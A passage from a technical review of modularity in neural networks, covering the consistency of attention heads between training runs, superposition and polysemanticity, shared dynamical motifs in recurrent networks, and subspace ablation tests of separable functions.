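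In a model with eight layers, the average similarity was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. Heads in the middle layers were the hardest to match and the least like other heads in their own layer. Deeper models varied more between runs. These scores don't measure what share of roles recur, because every head gets its best available match, even if no other head does the same job.

Weight decay made the heads of deeper models more similar between runs and hardly changed how well the models predicted text. How consistently heads develop therefore depends on more than random initialisation. Bali and colleagues also found that the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, was more consistent between runs than the heads were. They used a different similarity measure for it, so the two scores aren't directly comparable, but the result suggests that different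 sets of heads can produce similar combined activity.

The evidence for recurring roles is strongest for simple operations, such as attending to the previous token, and weaker for heads in the middle layers. Bali and colleagues tested only finished models, so it is unknown whether those heads differ from the start or diverge later in training.

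## Can a network be modular if its single neurons are not?

Bali and colleagues' comparison of training runs suggests that a model's combined activity can be more consistent than its individual attention heads. Similarly, a function could have its own direction in a layer's activity even if no neuron specialises in it.

### Rotating a layer by 45 degrees

Suppose a layer has two units, and a and b measure how strongly two features are present in the input. If unit 1's activity is a and unit 2's is b, each unit serves one feature. Rotating the activity by 45° changes it to

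h_1 = (a − b)/√2 and h_2 = (a + b)/√2

Feature a alone, at strength 1, now produces activities of 0.71 and 0.71, and feature b alone produces −0.71 and 0.71, so each unit responds equally strongly to both features. The next layer can still recover a as (h_1 + h_2)/√2 and b as (h_2 − h_1)/√2, so the rotation loses no information.

In the sum-and-difference example at the beginning, silencing one unit would damage both features, while removing activity along the direction (0.71, 0.71) would remove only feature a.

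Rotations preserve angles, so they can only separate features whose directions are at right angles. If h_1 = a + b and h_2 = b, features a and b have directions (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45° apart, so no rotation gives each feature its own axis. A more general linear map can, because h_1 − h_2 = a and h_2 = b. In the terms of Saha and colleagues, this layer has linear modularity but not orthogonal modularity.

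### When features outnumber units

A layer may also mix features because it has too few units for them. In a layer of m units, at most m directions can all be at right angles to each other. If the layer represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed this overlap, called superposition, as an explanation for neurons that respond to unrelated features. The rotated layer above doesn't count as superposition under the definition used in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), because its two directions don't overlap.

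The survey's smallest example stores two features in one unit. Each feature is either present (1) or absent (0), and the unit's activity is h = f_1 − f_2. The next layer recovers the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). This works unless both features are present, because h is then zero and so are both outputs.

If each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other, the average squared error is 2p². The alternative is to store only the first feature and always guess the second one's average, which gives an error of p(1 − p). Sharing the unit is better when p is below one third:

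| Probability of each feature | Error if the features share the unit | Error if one feature has the unit to itself |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.0099 |

Elhage and colleagues observed the same tendency in small trained networks, where common features had dedicated units and rare features shared units. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports that, in a similar network with 100 features and 20 hidden units, superposition increases as the features become rarer. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) finds that importance also matters, with many features either getting their own full dimension or being left out of the layer, depending on how much they affect the loss.

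A linear readout of the shared unit can explain at most half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. No linear map can give two features separate subspaces when the layer has only one dimension. Methods that look for separate subspaces therefore suit rotated features but can miss features in superposition.

It is less certain how much of this applies to large networks. Elhage and colleagues point out that the image classifier InceptionV1 has more mixed neurons in its later layers, where features are presumably rarer. They expect superposition to generalise, but are much less sure that the learning dynamics and geometric arrangements of features in their small networks will.

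### Mixing by chance

Neurons can also become mixed even when there are enough units for every feature. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) calls this incidental polysemanticity. The network in the paper reconstructs its input from a hidden layer, and a penalty on activity pushes each feature to concentrate in a single unit, usually the one that started with the largest weight for that feature. The best-aligned units had a similar advantage in Pinson's race. If one unit starts with the largest weight for two features, it may end up representing both.

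With m units, two features have the same best unit with probability 1/m. If their weights have opposite signs, the unit can represent both, like f_1 − f_2 above. If the signs are the same, the features interfere, and the one with the smaller weight loses its place in the unit. Half of the coincidences should therefore last. For n features, the expected number of pairs that share a unit is

n(n − 1) / (4m)

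With 256 features, this gives 64 pairs for 256 units, 16 for 1,024 units and 4 for 4,096 units. The number of mixed units in the trained networks followed this trend over this range of widths.

Under each explanation, widening a layer should have a different effect. If a shortage of units causes the mixing, it is no longer needed once the layer has 256 units. If chance causes it, the expected number of shared pairs halves each time the width doubles and falls to one at about 16,000 units. If the layer's features are only rotated, extra width should not make them line up with individual units.

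These predictions are hard to test in a large model, because nobody knows how many features it has and a wider model may learn more of them. The experiments also used inputs with only one feature at a time, so sharing a unit caused no errors. In real data, unrelated features sometimes occur together, and the resulting errors might lead training to put them in separate units.

### Shared steps in recurrent networks

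In the 2019 multitask experiments, most networks with ReLU-like units formed many groups, while most tanh networks had only two. The team had no explanation for this. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) proposed an explanation in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, for which they trained similar networks on 15 tasks. They argue that computations that could interfere with each other need directions at right angles, and that these directions tend to line up with individual units if activity can't be negative.

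Two activity patterns are at right angles when their inner product is zero. The inner product is the sum, over the units, of the product of each unit's two activities. If no activity is negative, this sum is zero only when no unit is active in both patterns, as with (1, 0) and (0, 1). The patterns (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71) are also at right angles, but they need a negative activity, which tanh units can produce and ReLU units can't.

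This can't be the whole explanation, because in the 2019 experiments most networks with rectified tanh units also had only two groups, even though those units are never negative either.

Driscoll and colleagues' main evidence concerns dynamical motifs, which are patterns of activity that each carry out one step of a task and that several tasks can share. For example, tasks that require the network to remember a direction use the same ring attractor, a ring of states in which the activity's position on the ring stores the direction.

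To check whether two tasks share a motif, they gradually changed the network's task signal from one task to the other and tracked the fixed points, the states in which activity stops changing. The relevant fixed point moved smoothly between two categorisation tasks, but jumped between "respond in the opposite direction after a delay" and "respond immediately". Smooth movement is evidence for a shared motif, but a jump is weaker evidence against one, because the fixed point might move smoothly if the signal took a different path between the two tasks.

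They also tested which units a motif depends on. Silencing one group of units impaired only the tasks with a delayed response. In those tasks, the fixed points barely moved while the stimulus was present, but the remembered direction no longer reached the output when the network should have responded. The group's role was therefore specific to one step within each of these tasks.

Networks could also reuse motifs to learn a new task. Driscoll and colleagues froze a trained network and adjusted only the weights of a new task signal. Networks that had learned two tasks containing the necessary steps learned the new task about as well as networks that had learned all 14 other tasks. Networks whose earlier tasks lacked one of those steps learned it slowly or unreliably.

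A shortage of units doesn't explain the sharing, because the sharing persisted in noiseless networks almost ten times larger. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* has since used the 15 tasks to test methods that model neural activity, but this doesn't add evidence for the motifs.

In tanh networks, the similarities between tasks resembled those in the other networks. Driscoll and colleagues concluded that tanh networks also have clusters, but that these clusters aren't aligned with single units. The evidence was correlational, so the conclusion still needed a causal test.

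### Removing a subspace instead of a set of neurons

Saha and colleagues provide such a test. For a pair of tasks, they learn a map from the network's activity to new coordinates and assign one block of coordinates to each task, leaving the rest unassigned. They train the map so that a simple readout can perform each task from its own block. Then they run the network again. At every moment, they set one block to zero, map the result back to the original units and let the network continue.

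A double-dissociation index measures the outcome. It equals the smaller of the two intended losses in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended losses, or zero if the difference is negative.

The main test used two tasks with no steps in common, responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger:

| Network | Separate units | After a rotation | After a general linear map |
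|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus (a smooth version of ReLU) | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

In the tanh network, 30% of the units looked specialised when Saha and colleagues compared how much each unit's activity varied in each task. But removing those units damaged the wrong task too much. A search for a better set of units raised the index only to 0.08.

The networks were right on more than 95% of trials, and random directions would be right on 20%, because any response within 36° of the target counted as correct. Reducing one task to guessing while sparing the other would therefore give an index of 0.75 to 0.8 rather than 1. By that standard, the softplus network separates the tasks almost completely and the tanh network separates them partially.

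Rotation isn't always sufficient. Saha and colleagues also trained ten tanh networks to judge either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on a context signal. Neither sets of units nor rotations separated the two judgements, but general linear maps did:

| Part removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 87% |
| Motion subspace | 51% | 84% |
| Colour subspace | 85% | 56% |
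| Everything outside the two subspaces | 72% | 72% |

Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so removing a subspace eliminates most of the ability it supports. But the last row shows that the two subspaces don't contain everything the network needs. The remaining activity supports both judgements about equally, so the network combines separable parts with shared or redundant ones.

### Separate information in vision and language models

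The abstract of Saha and colleagues' paper also describes ablations in vision and language models, but the experiments on those models test a weaker claim. The researchers learned separate subspaces for the content and style of images, and for the syntax and meaning of sentences, then checked which inputs were closest together in each subspace. In a style subspace, for example, an image's nearest neighbours should share its artistic style even if they show different scenes.

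For the vision transformer Swin-Base, they divided the share of neighbours with the right style in the style subspace by that share in the content subspace. A ratio of 1 means no separation. The ratio was 1.1 for sets of units, 7.2 after a rotation and 16.1 after a general linear map. The corresponding ratios for content were 1.0, 2.6 and 5.3.

Syntax and meaning showed a similar pattern in GPT-2 XL, where sets of units did not separate the two at all. Han and colleagues found separate sets of units in larger language models, but for much broader domains, such as language and formal reasoning. The main exception was ResNet image classifiers, where no type of map clearly separated style from content.

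Such tests show what a researcher can read from a layer, which may differ from what the network uses. For example, in the motion and colour networks, single directions accounted for about 77% of the variance in motion strength and about 76% in colour strength. Yet removing any one of these directions changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

The image subspaces correspond to a distinction outside the model. The style subspaces predicted brain scans of early visual areas better than the content subspaces did, while the content subspaces better predicted scans of higher areas. But this result doesn't show that removing a content subspace would impair object recognition without impairing judgements of texture. Saha and colleagues suggest that experiment as a next step.

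### Could the search create the separation?

A linear map of 256 units has 65,536 adjustable numbers, so a long enough search might find a split that separates almost any two tasks. Saha and colleagues scored the recurrent networks on 500 new trials per task, which rules out a split that works only on the trials used to find it, but the search could still be flexible enough to succeed on any network.

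They therefore tested the method in cases where it should fail. In the motion and colour networks, the learned maps had an average index of 0.26. Random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts averaged 0.001, and maps trained with shuffled labels averaged 0.01. Every control had a lower index than the learned map from the same network. In Swin-Base, the method also failed to separate content from style when the labels were shuffled.

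Shuffled labels are a fairly easy control because they leave nothing systematic to find. Looking for separation between real functions that overlap is a harder test. When Saha and colleagues tried to separate an image's exact content from its category, both subspaces still contained the content. For two pairs of tasks that shared steps, the index never exceeded 0.05, even with the most favourable settings.

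These low scores show that the search can fail, but they aren't evidence that the networks lack modules for those tasks. In one pair, the first task was to compare two stimuli shown together, and the second was to compare them across a delay. The second task needs everything the first one does, plus memory. Even in a perfectly modular network, damage to the module that does the comparison would impair both tasks, so a double dissociation is impossible.

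Saha and colleagues selected partly for the property they later reported, because during the search they kept whichever version of the map scored best on an approximate measure of dissociation. Choosing among about 20 versions per search is unlikely to explain the gap between 0.26 and 0.001. They tested random maps and shuffled answers only for the motion and colour networks. For the tanh network in the first table, the evidence is the held-out trials and the failure on overlapping tasks.

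The limit on how unevenly a map may stretch the space was also loose in some of the vision experiments, where a few maps stretched one direction about 10,000 times as much as another. None of these controls applied the method to an untrained network, which would help show whether training creates the separation or the inputs already provide it.

### Fractured and entangled representations

If the parts of a network are only rotated or skewed, the right map can separate them. Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, suspect that ordinary training causes a deeper disorder, which they call fractured entangled representation. They hypothesise that training a network for a specific objective, typically with SGD, tends to split what should be one function into redundant pieces and entangle them with pieces of other functions, so that behaviours that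 should be independent affect each other.

They base the hypothesis on observations from neuroevolution, the simulated evolution of networks. They distinguish a representation that is adequate for a task from one that is ideal. Good performance shows only that a representation is adequate. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) agrees with this point and develops it. Two representations can produce the same outputs on all the observed data but respond differently when someone intervenes on them, so accuracy alone can't refute the hypothesis.

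Some results described earlier fit the idea of fracturing. Csordás and colleagues' networks had to relearn the same operation for different inputs, which is the kind of duplication Kumar and colleagues describe.

Driscoll and colleagues' networks are a counterexample, because they reused one ring attractor in several tasks instead of learning a separate copy for each. Saha and colleagues' ablations are evidence against strong entanglement in the motion and colour networks, since removing the subspace for one judgement lowered performance on the other by only 3 or 4 percentage points. However, the shared activity outside the two subspaces could include redundant pieces.

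*Factorization Regret mediates compositional generalization in latent space* (2026) gives a further reason for doubt. It compares recurrent networks that had to infer several hidden variables from a series of observations. The fully trained network still represented the variables separately at the end of the series. A network in which training had changed only the input and output weights represented them separately at the start of the series but had entangled them by the end. Training all the weights prevented entanglement in this case, although the experiment was designed to test a different idea, which concerned how information mixes over time.

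These counterexamples all come from recurrent networks on artificial tasks, many of which researchers had built from recognisable parts. They show that ordinary training doesn't always produce fractured and entangled representations, but they provide little evidence about how common such representations are in large vision and language models. The separate subspaces that Saha and colleagues found in those models don't settle the question either, because the hypothesis is about the effects of changing one function, and their retrieval tests changed nothing inside the models.
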